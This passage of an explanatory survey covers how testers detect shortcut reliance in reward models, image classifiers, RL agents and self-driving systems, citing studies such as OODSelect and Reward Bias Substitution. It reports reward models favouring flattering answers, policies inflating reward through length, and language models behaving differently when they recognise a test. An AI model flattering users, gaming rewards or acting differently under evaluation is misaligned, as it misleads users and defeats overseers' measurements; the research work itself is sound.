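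The researchers measured how often a reward model chose the answer with more of the feature, and how often its choice differed from people's majority vote. The second measure is needed because the answers in a pair also differ somewhat in quality. A vague answer is usually worse than a specific one, and a list can be easier to read than a paragraph. The models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs. That figure alone would overstate their bias, because people usually preferred the lists too, and the models disagreed with them in only about 15% of these pairs.

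Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with people in 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in over 50%, which is worse than chance. In pairs testing agreement with the user, the reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but disagreed with them in 40.6% of pairs, so they often favoured flattery on different questions. The general language models chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of these pairs, against about 50% for people. Each pair had only three votes, so even a very good model would still disagree with people in some pairs.

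The researchers traced part of the problem to the training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. To reduce reliance on such features, the researchers added training pairs in which the losing answer had more of the suspected feature. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The models' average accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used collection of test pairs, hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that average would not have seen that reliance on vagueness or jargon had fallen.

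*DynaCF* (2026) removes formatting, wordiness or tone from the preferred answer, leaves the rejected answer unchanged, and records whether the reward model's preference flips. If no valid rewrite exists, the method sets the pair's sensitivity to zero, so an untested pair looks the same as a stable one. Testers should report untested pairs separately.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses a simpler edit, adding the same prefix to both answers in a random 30% of test pairs. The added text is known exactly, but a fixed prefix covers only one form of the feature. The same study groups answers to mathematical questions by length and compares their average rewards. Some ordinary reward models gave longer answers lower scores, although the usual complaint is that reward models favor longer answers. This comparison does not control for correctness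 or question difficulty, which may also vary with answer length.

### Why it is hard to change only one feature of a text

Changing one feature of a text and nothing else is much harder than replacing a red mug with a blue one of the same shape. A longer answer usually contains either more information or more repetition, and both affect its quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) notes the reverse problem, that rewriting an answer to change something that matters can inadvertently alter its style.

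Language models make the rewriting easy but also introduce unrequested changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with film reviews and a feature that should not matter, whether the first word starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote a review to start with a consonant, it also corrected the errors. In one example, the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would therefore suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points.

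They solve this by rewriting the text twice. The second rewrite restores the initial vowel but not the typing errors, and in this example its reward was also −5.6. Subtracting one reward from the other gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, the expected effect of the first letter. Across many reviews, the double rewrite gave estimates near zero however many typing errors the researchers added, while the single rewrite's estimates became more misleading as the errors increased.

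The method depends on two assumptions. First, the rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. This would fail for length if the rewriter added facts when lengthening an answer and removed them when shortening one, because the two versions would then differ in content as well. Second, the unintended changes must add a fixed amount to the reward, whatever the value of the tested feature. If a reward model penalized long answers only when they contained typing errors, the double rewrite would miss this interaction because both versions would be free of errors.

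With the correction, Reber and colleagues estimated much smaller effects of length for several leading reward models than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that some reported length bias may come mainly from flaws in the measurement. Bharadwaj and colleagues made their pairs with the double-rewrite method, so their results largely avoid the simplest version of this error.

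Two studies from 2026 use related methods. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* compares two rewrites of different lengths that are meant to have the same content. *BiasReducer* rewrites text in both directions, such as expanding and contracting it, and pools the differences to estimate what the rewriting process itself changes. Testers still need to read a sample of the results because there is no independent standard for a perfect rewrite.

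### Do reward-model tests predict the trained policy's behaviour?

Reward-model scores give only a limited indication of how well training will go. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained policies with a range of reward models and found that very low scores on its benchmark roughly predicted poor policies, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or had been trained on different kinds of questions, even if the reward model scored highly.

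*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise reports that reward models with better RewardBench scores did not necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain why a fixed set of test pairs cannot settle the matter. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, the model before this stage of training. The best policy under that penalty gives each answer *y* to a question a probability proportional to

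π_ref(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β)

where π_ref(*y*) is the answer's probability under the reference policy, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The result depends on what the reference policy already tends to write, which a fixed test set doesn't measure.

Suppose a reward model gives confident answers 2 points more than equally good cautious ones, and β is 1. If 1% of the reference policy's answers are confident, training raises the share to about 7%, and if 50% are, training raises it to about 88%. The reward model and its test accuracy are the same in both cases. Doubling all the rewards would raise the 7% to about 36%, but accuracy would not change because every pair would keep its order.

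Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result for repairs meant to remove a bias from a reward model. A repair can succeed, shift the policy's reliance to another feature, or remove so much that answers get worse. They construct cases in which these three outcomes produce identical results on a fixed test set, even if the tester knows every answer's true quality. To distinguish the outcomes, developers have to compare policies trained before and after the repair and measure features that the repair did not target.

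They also tested published repairs by generating several answers to each question and selecting the one with the highest reward. One repair reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models, when answers to all questions were pooled. This pooled figure greatly overstated the repair's success, because among answers to the same question, four of the five reward models then favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the repair.

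In another experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an added penalty on length, using four training runs for each penalty strength. At the strongest setting, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty left open-ended accuracy and confidence about the same, so the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that a length penalty discourages cautious qualifications, which make answers longer.

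A test of length alone would have counted this repair as a success. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user in the trained policy, and using at least two reference policies. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared without another taking its place. Even their own procedure can rule out new biases only among the features it measures.

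## Failures outside the list of suspected features

Scenario sets can only test features that somebody suspected. Suppose that while the invented kitchen robot was being trained, the mug nearly always stood on a coaster and the other object never did. Suppose also that the robot learned to fetch whatever stands on a coaster, and to use shape only when the counter has no coaster. Testers who listed only colour, position and size would have no reason to put coasters in their kitchens, so the robot would pass all eight cells. It would then bring the jug instead of the mug in any home where the jug stands on the coaster. More episodes per cell or a larger covering array would not reveal this failure, because neither adds a feature to the list.

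The main objection to scenario sets is that they can miss failures caused by features nobody suspected. Researchers commonly respond in two ways. They can reanalyse natural data, which nobody constructed to test a particular feature, and look for groups of examples on which models fail consistently. Or they can have a program search for situations in which an agent fails. Both methods can find features that nobody listed, but natural data contain only the conflicts that happened to occur, and a search program can change only what its simulator lets it change.

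### Accuracy on the line

The objection matters more if harmful, unlisted shortcuts are common. One well-known set of results seemed to show that they are rare. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained image models on several datasets and tested each model on new images from the training source and on images from a shifted source, such as wildlife cameras in new places. They then plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted images against its accuracy on images from the training source.

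In most cases the points lay close to a rising straight line. Models usually lost accuracy on the shifted data, but those that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line. The line is straightest after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the value below which that share of a standard bell curve lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2.

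For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in transformed accuracy on a newly collected set of similar photographs. For satellite images from later years it accounted for 98.4%, even though Miller and colleagues scored each model on the region of the world where it was least accurate. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

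People took this as good news. If the more accurate models owed their advantage to a shortcut, they should do worst on data where the shortcut misleads, so the line should slope downward. Such slopes seemed to be missing. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues, quoted in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022), reported no trade-off in which more accurate models relied on spurious features that failed elsewhere.

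Miller and colleagues reported exceptions to the line. On Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of chance, to 95% at a new one. In their mathematical model of when to expect a line, a shift moves the average features of each class in a random direction. When there are many features, this direction is nearly unrelated to the features any particular model relies on, so the shift affects all models similarly. Departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of features. The line can break down if someone who knows the models chooses the direction. A reversed shortcut is closer to this case because it changes exactly the feature that the models use.

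Teney and colleagues found downward slopes by comparing a different selection of models. They took networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer, for one to ten passes over the data. Within most networks, the versions that scored higher at familiar hospitals scored lower at the new one. The pattern became clearer when they trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty for relying on the same features. The pattern disappeared when they kept only the versions with ten passes of ordinary training and pooled all the networks, which is closer to how earlier studies chose their models. They also found downward slopes, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. Developers often stop training when accuracy on familiar data peaks, and on such datasets this can select a version that does worse on shifted data.

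### How a rising line can hide a reversal

Even a rising line does not show that better models are better on every kind of shifted example. Suppose that developers test two kitchen robots in new homes, and that the jug stands on a coaster in 20% of the episodes there:

| Invented example | No misleading coaster (80%) | Jug on the coaster (20%) | Average in new homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 80% | 50% | 74% |
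| Robot B | 90% | 30% | 78% |

If robot B also did better in the training kitchens, a line through the two robots' results slopes upward. Yet robot B does worse in exactly the episodes where the coaster is misleading, and the average does not show this.

Here the coaster is known, so anyone can split the episodes. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, propose a method for finding such a group when nobody knows what to split by. Their method, OODSelect, looks for a subset of the shifted data on which models that are better on familiar data do worse. It works as follows:

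1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same familiar data, varying their design, their settings and any earlier training.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out familiar data. Then record whether it gets each shifted example right (1) or wrong (0), which gives a large table with one row per model and one column per example.
3. Divide the models at random into three groups: 60% for choosing the subset, 20% for comparing versions of the method and 20% for the final test.
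4. Choose a subset size *S* and give each shifted example *j* a weight *s*ⱼ between 0 and 1. A model's accuracy on the subset is the weighted share of examples it gets right.
5. Adjust the weights in small steps to make the following quantity as low as possible, where both accuracies are on the probit scale:

   correlation(familiar accuracy, subset accuracy) + λ(*S* − Σ*s*ⱼ)²

The first term favours examples on which the better models do worse. The second is a penalty, with strength λ, that keeps the total weight near *S*. Most weights end up near 0 or 1, so the result is close to a list of examples. The next step is to compute the correlation on the final group of models, which had no influence on the choice of examples.

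Salaudeen and colleagues repeat this for many values of *S* and recommend reporting the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

### What OODSelect found

Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. They used 71,433 images from another institution as the shifted data. Across all of these images, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, it was −0.60.

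The appendix of the paper gives −0.46 for a subset of the same size, along with results for other datasets. It also gives rank correlations, which use only the order of the models and so depend less on a few extreme ones. For comparison, the researchers drew subsets of the same size at random and also took the examples that models most often got wrong:

| Shifted data | Correlation, all examples | Selected examples | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected | Correlation, random subset | Correlation, most misclassified |
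|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Wildlife photographs (Terra Incognita) | 0.89 | 1,000 of 6,122 | −0.77 | −0.22 | 0.89 | −0.24 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Tissue images from one hospital | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

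The random subsets behave like the full data, so the smaller sample size alone does not cause the reversal. The most-misclassified examples test whether OODSelect simply picks hard ones. Among the X-rays, sets of 5,000 to 10,000 of these examples had correlations of about −0.4, but OODSelect reached −0.98 or lower at the same sizes. Difficulty therefore explains at most a small part of the reversal. Choosing the images that looked least like the training data also failed to match OODSelect's results and often gave positive correlations. An image can look unusual without a shortcut conflicting with the right answer.

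Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions. That is true for the X-rays and especially for the online comments. But for the tissue images and the sketches, the rank correlation is positive, so those reversals probably depend on a minority of models with unusual accuracies. The wildlife result is weak by rank at 1,000 photographs but clearer at 1,500, where the correlation is −0.40 and the rank correlation is −0.54. There is little evidence of a reversal in PACS. In the abstract of the conference version, Salaudeen and colleagues claim only that pooling unlike examples "can" produce the rising line, which fits these results better than the statement in another version that it often does.

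### How far to trust the selected subsets

A program that looks for a negative correlation may find one by chance. In any large test set, the better models will get some examples wrong for no particular reason, and collecting those examples would produce a meaningless reversal. The final group of models guards against this, because chance errors in one group would not recur in another. For the X-rays, the reversal also persisted when the models used to choose the examples had different architectures from those used for testing, though the size of the correlation changed. Models trained on these data therefore seem to share a pattern of errors.

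However, Salaudeen and colleagues held out models but not images, so their result applies only to the 55,000 X-rays they selected. Their method gives no rule for deciding whether a new patient's X-ray belongs in that set.

In the X-ray result, better models could be doing worse on far fewer than 77% of patients, because a correlation measures how consistently one quantity falls as another rises, not how far it falls. If every model gives the same answers on 90 of 100 images and the better models do slightly worse on the other ten, the correlation over all 100 is still strongly negative.

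Wrong labels could produce a similar pattern. If a healthy lung is labelled "abnormal", a better model is more likely to classify it as healthy, and the test will count this as an error. The comparison with the most-misclassified examples makes evenly spread label errors an unlikely explanation, but label errors of a particular kind could still explain the pattern. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of the selected images by hand.

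The biggest limitation of scenario testing is that it produces a list of examples, not a feature. In the X-ray data, one category of pleural condition (affecting the lining of the lungs) was present in 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. This seven-point difference gives doctors something to investigate, but it does not identify what the models rely on. For ordinary photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models write captions and propose what set the selected images apart. The proposals for wildlife photographs included frost and motion blur, which are plausible, but one proposal for photographs of everyday objects such as cars and chairs was "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers call the results inconsistent and add that some features may be imperceptible to people. They cite earlier work in which AI systems could predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using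 features that nobody has been able to identify.

The reversal did not appear in vision-language models that the researchers had not trained on these datasets. On the selected examples, the correlation for these models was 0.94 for the X-rays, 0.84 for the wildlife photographs and 0.78 for the sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that such models are robust, because the models may have seen both the "familiar" and the "shifted" images in training, or neither. The result still suggests that the reversal comes from what models learn from a particular training set rather than from the images alone. A subset that reveals this failure in one family of models may therefore be of little use for testing another.

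Finally, the method requires training many models, 4,200 for one dataset. The researchers point out that this is needed only once per dataset, and they have published their subsets. But a company with one kitchen robot cannot train thousands of variants to find out which episodes the better variants fail, and the published subsets contain images and comments, not episodes.

### Are the benchmarks misspecified?

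Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks meant to test robustness to spurious correlations use shifted data in which those correlations still hold. Models that rely on them would then still do well, so accuracy on the line is unsurprising.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. This shortcut will still help on test images from a second hospital if most diagnosed patients there also have a tube, even if the scanners and patients differ. The test would have to include patients with untreated collapsed lungs to expose the shortcut.

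*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, states the condition more generally. A shift tests reliance on a non-causal feature if the feature's correlation with the label reverses or becomes noisy enough. The researchers show that benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still had this correlation, known as accuracy on the line. They recommend preferring datasets without it and looking for events, such as a pandemic, that naturally break correlations between features and labels.

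This argument weakens the case that harmful shortcuts are rare, since a test on which shortcuts still work cannot measure the harm they do. But it does not show that harmful shortcuts are common. If researchers keep only the benchmarks on which accuracy on the line fails, they have selected for harmful shifts, just as testers do when they build only conflict scenarios. Such benchmarks can be used to compare methods of removing shortcuts, but not to estimate how often shortcuts cause harm.

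Researchers also disagree about which correlations to call spurious. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues discuss the view, which they associate with Wenzel and colleagues, that a correlation is not spurious if it keeps holding across natural datasets. They reply that a correlation such as the link between occupation and gender may hold in both training and test data and still lead to wrong outputs for people who don't fit it. They are right under the definition used in the kitchen example, because a coaster does not make an object a mug however often the two appear together. The opposing view is more persuasive as a claim about averages, since relying on a stable correlation can reduce the total number of errors.

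When shifted data has no labels, developers sometimes use algorithms to predict how well a model will perform on it. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current algorithms fail on datasets whose subgroups carry strong spurious correlations. On another dataset, which was divided by category and lacked such correlations, the predictions ranked performance fairly well. These algorithms thus seem least reliable when a hidden shortcut has the largest effect on performance.

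### Searching for dangerous situations

When an agent runs in a simulator, a program can also create situations that no existing data contain. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning (2022)* demonstrates this on the video game Super Mario Bros. The program needs no list of suspected features, only a way to try actions and recognise success and failure.

It first looks for a way through the level by depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before trying another:

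1. From the current state, try an action and see which state follows.
2. If the new state is safe and not already on the search's record of visited states, continue from there.
3. If the character dies, return to the previous state and try a different action. If every action from a state fails, mark that state as a dead end and go back one more step.
4. Stop on reaching the goal. The path without its dead ends is the reference trace, a known way to complete the task.
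5. Mark each state on the reference trace from which the search entered a dead end. The researchers call these boundary states.

In a small example from the paper, the search moves from state 0 to state 1, tries a branch through states 2 to 5 that ends in failure, and returns to state 1. A different action then leads to states 6 and 7. From state 7, the search tries another failing branch through states 8 and 9, returns to state 7, and reaches the goal at state 10. The reference trace is 0, 1, 6, 7, 10, and the boundary states are 1 and 7. For Mario, a boundary state might be the last moment when he can still jump over a pit.

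The same action can have different results on different tries, so the program has to repeat it. If a result has probability 0.1, 22 repetitions give a 90% chance of observing it at least once, by the same formula as for meeting a rare conflict in random episodes.

The trained agent takes part only from this point. The tester replays the reference trace up to a boundary state, hands control to the agent and records whether it survives. Other tests hand over control a few steps earlier or later. A more thorough version goes back *k* steps from the boundary state and plays every possible sequence of *k* actions before handing over control. With six possible actions and *k* = 2, this gives 36 tests per boundary state. The tester runs each test several times because the outcomes vary.

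Because the search examines the game rather than the agent, testers can use the same tests for every agent they train. But the search finds places where a mistake has serious consequences and does not identify the features that cause mistakes. If an agent misjudges jumps whenever a certain cloud is in view, the tests will reveal this only if the cloud is near a boundary state. The handover also puts the agent in situations it might never reach on its own, so a failure may have little effect in ordinary play. Finally, any search of this kind misses shortcuts that do not end in a recognised failure, such as a needless web search followed by a correct answer.

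### When reward guides the search

A search can also use the agent's own behaviour to decide what to test next. This is a form of adversarial testing, in which the tester looks for inputs that make a system fail. Usually, the program runs some episodes, picks those with low reward and slightly alters their starting conditions, in the hope that a small change will turn a poor result into a failure.

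In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) trained agents for four simulated tasks until failures were rare, between 56 and 226 in 100,000 random tests. They then counted how many tests different methods needed to find a first failure, averaged over 20 runs. One method, MDPFuzz, chooses which starting conditions to alter based on reward and a measure of how unfamiliar the agent's states are.

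Prior Random Testing (PRT) chooses tests without using reward. It places each new test far from earlier ones, starting where a person would expect the task to be hardest. For example, if earlier tests used values of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next would tend to fall near 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, rather than at 0.5, the midpoint of the largest gap, which is only 0.2 away.

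| Task | Random tests | MDPFuzz | PRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole: balance a pole on a cart | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander: land on a pad | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Mountain Car: build up speed to climb a hill | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Humanoid: walk without falling | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

In Mountain Car, the agent loses one point for every step it takes to reach the flag and fails if it takes more than 200. Starting positions near those that fail therefore lead to slow successes with low rewards, so a search that moves toward lower rewards finds the failures. MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests, not counting the 2,000 successful episodes that Lin and colleagues ran beforehand to prepare it.

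In Cart Pole, every successful episode earns exactly 500 points, so reward does not distinguish a narrow success from an easy one. MDPFuzz needed nearly five times as many tests as random sampling. In Lunar Lander, reward was misleading because episodes in the middle of the range of starting forces earned low rewards but succeeded, while the failures lay near one corner. The Humanoid results were mixed. Some failures were next to episodes with middling rewards, but high-reward episodes also surrounded them. PRT had the lowest average, but its advantage over two of the other methods was not statistically significant. The researchers had to switch off part of MDPFuzz for this task because preparing it would have taken more than twelve days.

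The kitchen robot's task resembles Cart Pole, because the robot would earn the same reward whether it went straight to the mug or reached for the jug and corrected itself at the last moment. A tester could guide the search better by recording how close the gripper came to the wrong object.

Part of the original objection still applies to PRT, despite its good results, because the method relies on a person's idea of what makes a task hard. In Mountain Car, the researchers expected the worst starting position to be near −0.5, but the failures were near −0.3, which helps explain why PRT did less well there. Spreading the tests out offers some protection against a wrong guess. But each test case in this study was a set of two to 47 numbers describing the start of the episode, such as the speed of the cart or the angle of a joint, so the search could not test a feature without a number, such as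 the colour of the cart. An automated search replaces the list of suspected features with a list of adjustable ones, which is usually much longer but still finite.

### From a failure to a controlled scenario

A failed episode does not show which of its many details caused the failure. Suppose a simulator can add ordinary kitchen clutter, and a search finds an episode in which the robot brings a jug even though the mug is red, on the left and larger. None of the listed features conflicts with choosing the mug, so something else must have caused the failure.

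The tester first reruns the episode several times to rule out a slip of the gripper. The tester then finds a similar episode in which the robot succeeded and changes the failed one to match it, one detail at a time. Moving the plates or dimming the lamp makes no difference, but when the tester removes the coaster from under the jug, the robot fetches the mug. If no single change fixes the failure, the cause may be an interaction between details, and the tester has to try changes in pairs.

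At this point the coaster is only a candidate, because the episode that suggested the idea is also the evidence for it. To test it, the tester takes new kitchens with different mugs, jugs and coasters, and in each one runs an episode with the coaster under the mug, one with it under the jug and one without it. An upturned saucer under the jug would show whether the robot responds to coasters or to anything that raises an object slightly. If the mug usually stood on a coaster in the training data, that is further support. If the result holds, the coaster becomes a fourth feature with its own values for agreement and conflict, and the full design grows from eight cells to sixteen.

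The same steps could begin with a subset from OODSelect, but a tester cannot easily remove a pleural condition from an X-ray and leave everything else unchanged. Changing one feature at a time is much easier in a simulator. Lin and colleagues found that many failures formed compact blocks, such as high starting speeds in one direction, and that similar blocks appeared in agents trained by different algorithms. A block is fairly easy to describe as a feature. Other failures were isolated points with no obvious common property. A tester can keep these isolated cases and rerun them on later versions of the agent, but they do not justify a general claim about what the agent relies on.

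### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

A search program looks for failures on purpose, so the number it finds depends on how it searches. Lin and colleagues' Cart Pole agent failed in 226 of 100,000 random tests, or about 0.23%. On the same agent, PRT found its first failure after 63 tests on average, and MDPFuzz after 2,341. Estimating the failure rate from these averages would give 1.6% for PRT, seven times too high, and 0.04% for MDPFuzz, about five times too low.

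Counting all the failures that a search finds can be even more misleading. When QD, another method in the study, finds a failure, it makes many small changes to it. It found many failures this way, but they were similar to one another, and it missed a separate group of failures in Cart Pole entirely. If a search for the kitchen robot's failures produced 400 episodes with a jug on a coaster, with the jug moved by a centimetre each time, the tester would have found only one shortcut.

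For the same reason, a fall in the count after retraining does not prove that the robot has improved, since the search may have covered different conditions. Developers can rerun the old failures to see whether retraining fixed them, then run a new search with the same number of tests to look for others. Even the 0.23% from random tests applies only to the range of starting conditions that the researchers chose.

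## Estimating real-world failure rates from scenario scores

A scenario set yields a failure rate for each cell. To estimate how often the system will fail in deployment, a tester multiplies each cell's failure rate, *f*ᵢ, by the fraction of deployment episodes that fall in that cell, *p*ᵢ, and adds the results:

estimated failure rate = *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*f*ₖ

The formula for average reward has the same form. In a random test, the sample also provides the frequencies of the scenarios, but a tester who constructs the scenarios measures only their failure rates and has to get the frequencies from another source, such as photographs of people's kitchen counters.

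### Weighting the kitchen robot's cells

The invented kitchen robot with the colour-and-position shortcut succeeds in 5% of episodes in two of its eight cells and in 99% in the other six. Weighting the cells equally gives (6 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.05)/8 = 75.5%, which would be its success rate if a quarter of all counters had a double conflict. Weighting them by deployment frequency, with double conflicts in 0.5% of episodes, gives 98.53%. If double conflicts rise to 5% of episodes, the success rate falls to 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 94.3%.

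Running the same number of episodes in every cell gives a poor estimate of the total failure rate, because most deployment episodes fall in the cell where nothing conflicts. If the robot passes all twenty episodes there, its true failure rate in that cell could be as high as 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20)), at 95% confidence. An error of 40 percentage points in the failure rate for double conflicts would change the total by only 0.2 points. Random episodes cover the common cells with little effort, so constructed scenarios are better saved for the rare ones.

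### How wrong assumptions distort the estimate

The weighted sum equals the true failure rate only if five assumptions hold. The cells must cover everything that matters, and their frequencies must be right. Constructed episodes must resemble real ones in the same cell. The system must behave the same way under test as in use, and deploying it must not change the frequencies. These invented examples show what happens to the robot's estimated success rate of 98.5% when one assumption fails:

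| Assumption that fails | What happens in homes | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | In 2% of episodes the jug stands on a coaster, which always misleads the robot | 96.6% |
| Frequencies | Double conflicts make up 5% of episodes, not 0.5% | 94.3% |
| Resemblance | Real counters are more cluttered, so ordinary failures rise from 1% to 3% | 96.5% |
| Same behaviour | The robot moves faster than in the tests, so ordinary failures rise from 1% to 2% | 97.5% |
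| No feedback | The robot puts clean mugs away on the right, so double conflicts rise to 5% | 94.3% |

The frequency error can arise even when a tester has measured every feature correctly. Suppose that 5% of mugs are the wrong colour and 10% stand on the wrong side. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of 0.5% double conflicts, which is correct only if colour and position are independent. If every mug of the wrong colour also stands on the wrong side, double conflicts make up 5% of episodes, and the robot fails almost four times as often as estimated. Testers therefore need to count combinations of features in real homes, which takes more data than counting each feature separately.

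The feedback example also leads to the same 5%, because once the robot has put every mug on the right, each blue mug creates a double conflict. Feedback can also reduce failures, for instance if people learn not to ask for the blue mug. The success rate measured in the first week would then underestimate the rate in later months.

Suppose the tested cells leave out a known fraction *u* of deployment, and the failure rate in the part they cover is *F*. The true failure rate must then lie between (1 − *u*)*F* and (1 − *u*)*F* + *u*. For *u* = 2% and *F* = 1.47%, the range is 1.4% to 3.4%. But a tester who never thought of coasters can't measure *u*, so the bound is most useful for gaps the tester already knows about, such as outdoor kitchens.

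*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) formally describes how a simulated test can differ from reality. In its example, an agent trained in a driving simulator without ambulances cannot distinguish a road with an ambulance from one without, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. In general, many real states correspond to a single simulated state. The paper calls the simulated state a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one of those real states. Observing one unacceptable action therefore proves that a blind spot exists, but no number of acceptable actions can rule one out, because the agent's action might be unacceptable in a real state that has not yet been observed.

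A cell such as "blue mug on the right" also covers thousands of real counters, and *f*ᵢ is an average over only the ones the tester built. Small errors in *f*ᵢ matter most in common cells. In the table, a two-point error in the robot's ordinary failure rate throws off the overall estimate about as much as a shortcut that nobody tested for.

Test conditions can also change what the system does or how long it has to do it. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested an agent in which a language model writes code to control a low-cost robot arm. The time limit was 30 seconds for most tasks and 75 for the longest, excluding the time the model spent computing, when the simulator paused or the physical arm held still. With computing time included, the median episode on the physical arm took 197 seconds. A user who applied the same limits to the total time would have counted at least half of those episodes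 as failures. Language models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested.

### Exposure and conditional failure on the road

This calculation is most developed in automated driving. Engineers call the frequency of a scenario per mile its exposure. The conditional failure rate is the probability of a crash once the scenario has begun. Multiplying the two for each scenario and adding the results gives the crash rate per mile.

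In an invented example, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles, and the car hits one in 1,000 of these pedestrians. This scenario then causes one crash per 100 million miles. In 20 million miles of driving, a company would see about 200 such encounters, enough to estimate exposure well, but probably no crash. The company can estimate the conditional failure rate by staging thousands of encounters in a simulator and some with dummies on a test track.

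Exposure depends partly on how the car drives. The exposure figures may come from recordings of human drivers, and a car that keeps well away from parked vans has fewer sudden encounters than those drivers do. A company that moves its cars from suburbs to city centres also has to measure exposure again.

In February 2024, Waymo announced a recall of the software in its driverless taxis after two of them hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes, and in this rare situation the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. The crashes show that failures in a fleet are not independent. Every car runs the same software and will tend to make the same mistake, so these two crashes are closer to one observation than to two. Waymo's account does not show that the software relied on a spurious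 feature.

### Why road mileage is a slow test

A simpler approach is to drive the cars on public roads and count crashes. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles this would take. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. As a rough estimate, using the rule of three, an automated fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need nearly 14 years to cover that distance.

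Showing that the cars are better than people takes far longer. Let λ₀ be the human death rate per mile and λ the fleet's. Over *n* miles, the fleet's expected number of deaths is *n*λ, with a standard deviation of √(*n*λ). To establish a difference with 95% confidence, the expected shortfall, *n*(λ₀ − λ), should be at least 1.645 standard deviations. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 1.645²λ / (λ₀ − λ)²

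For a fleet that is 20% safer, this comes to about 5.4 billion miles, or almost 250 years for the same hundred cars. Even then, the test has only about a 50% chance of succeeding, because the fleet may by chance have more deaths than expected. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

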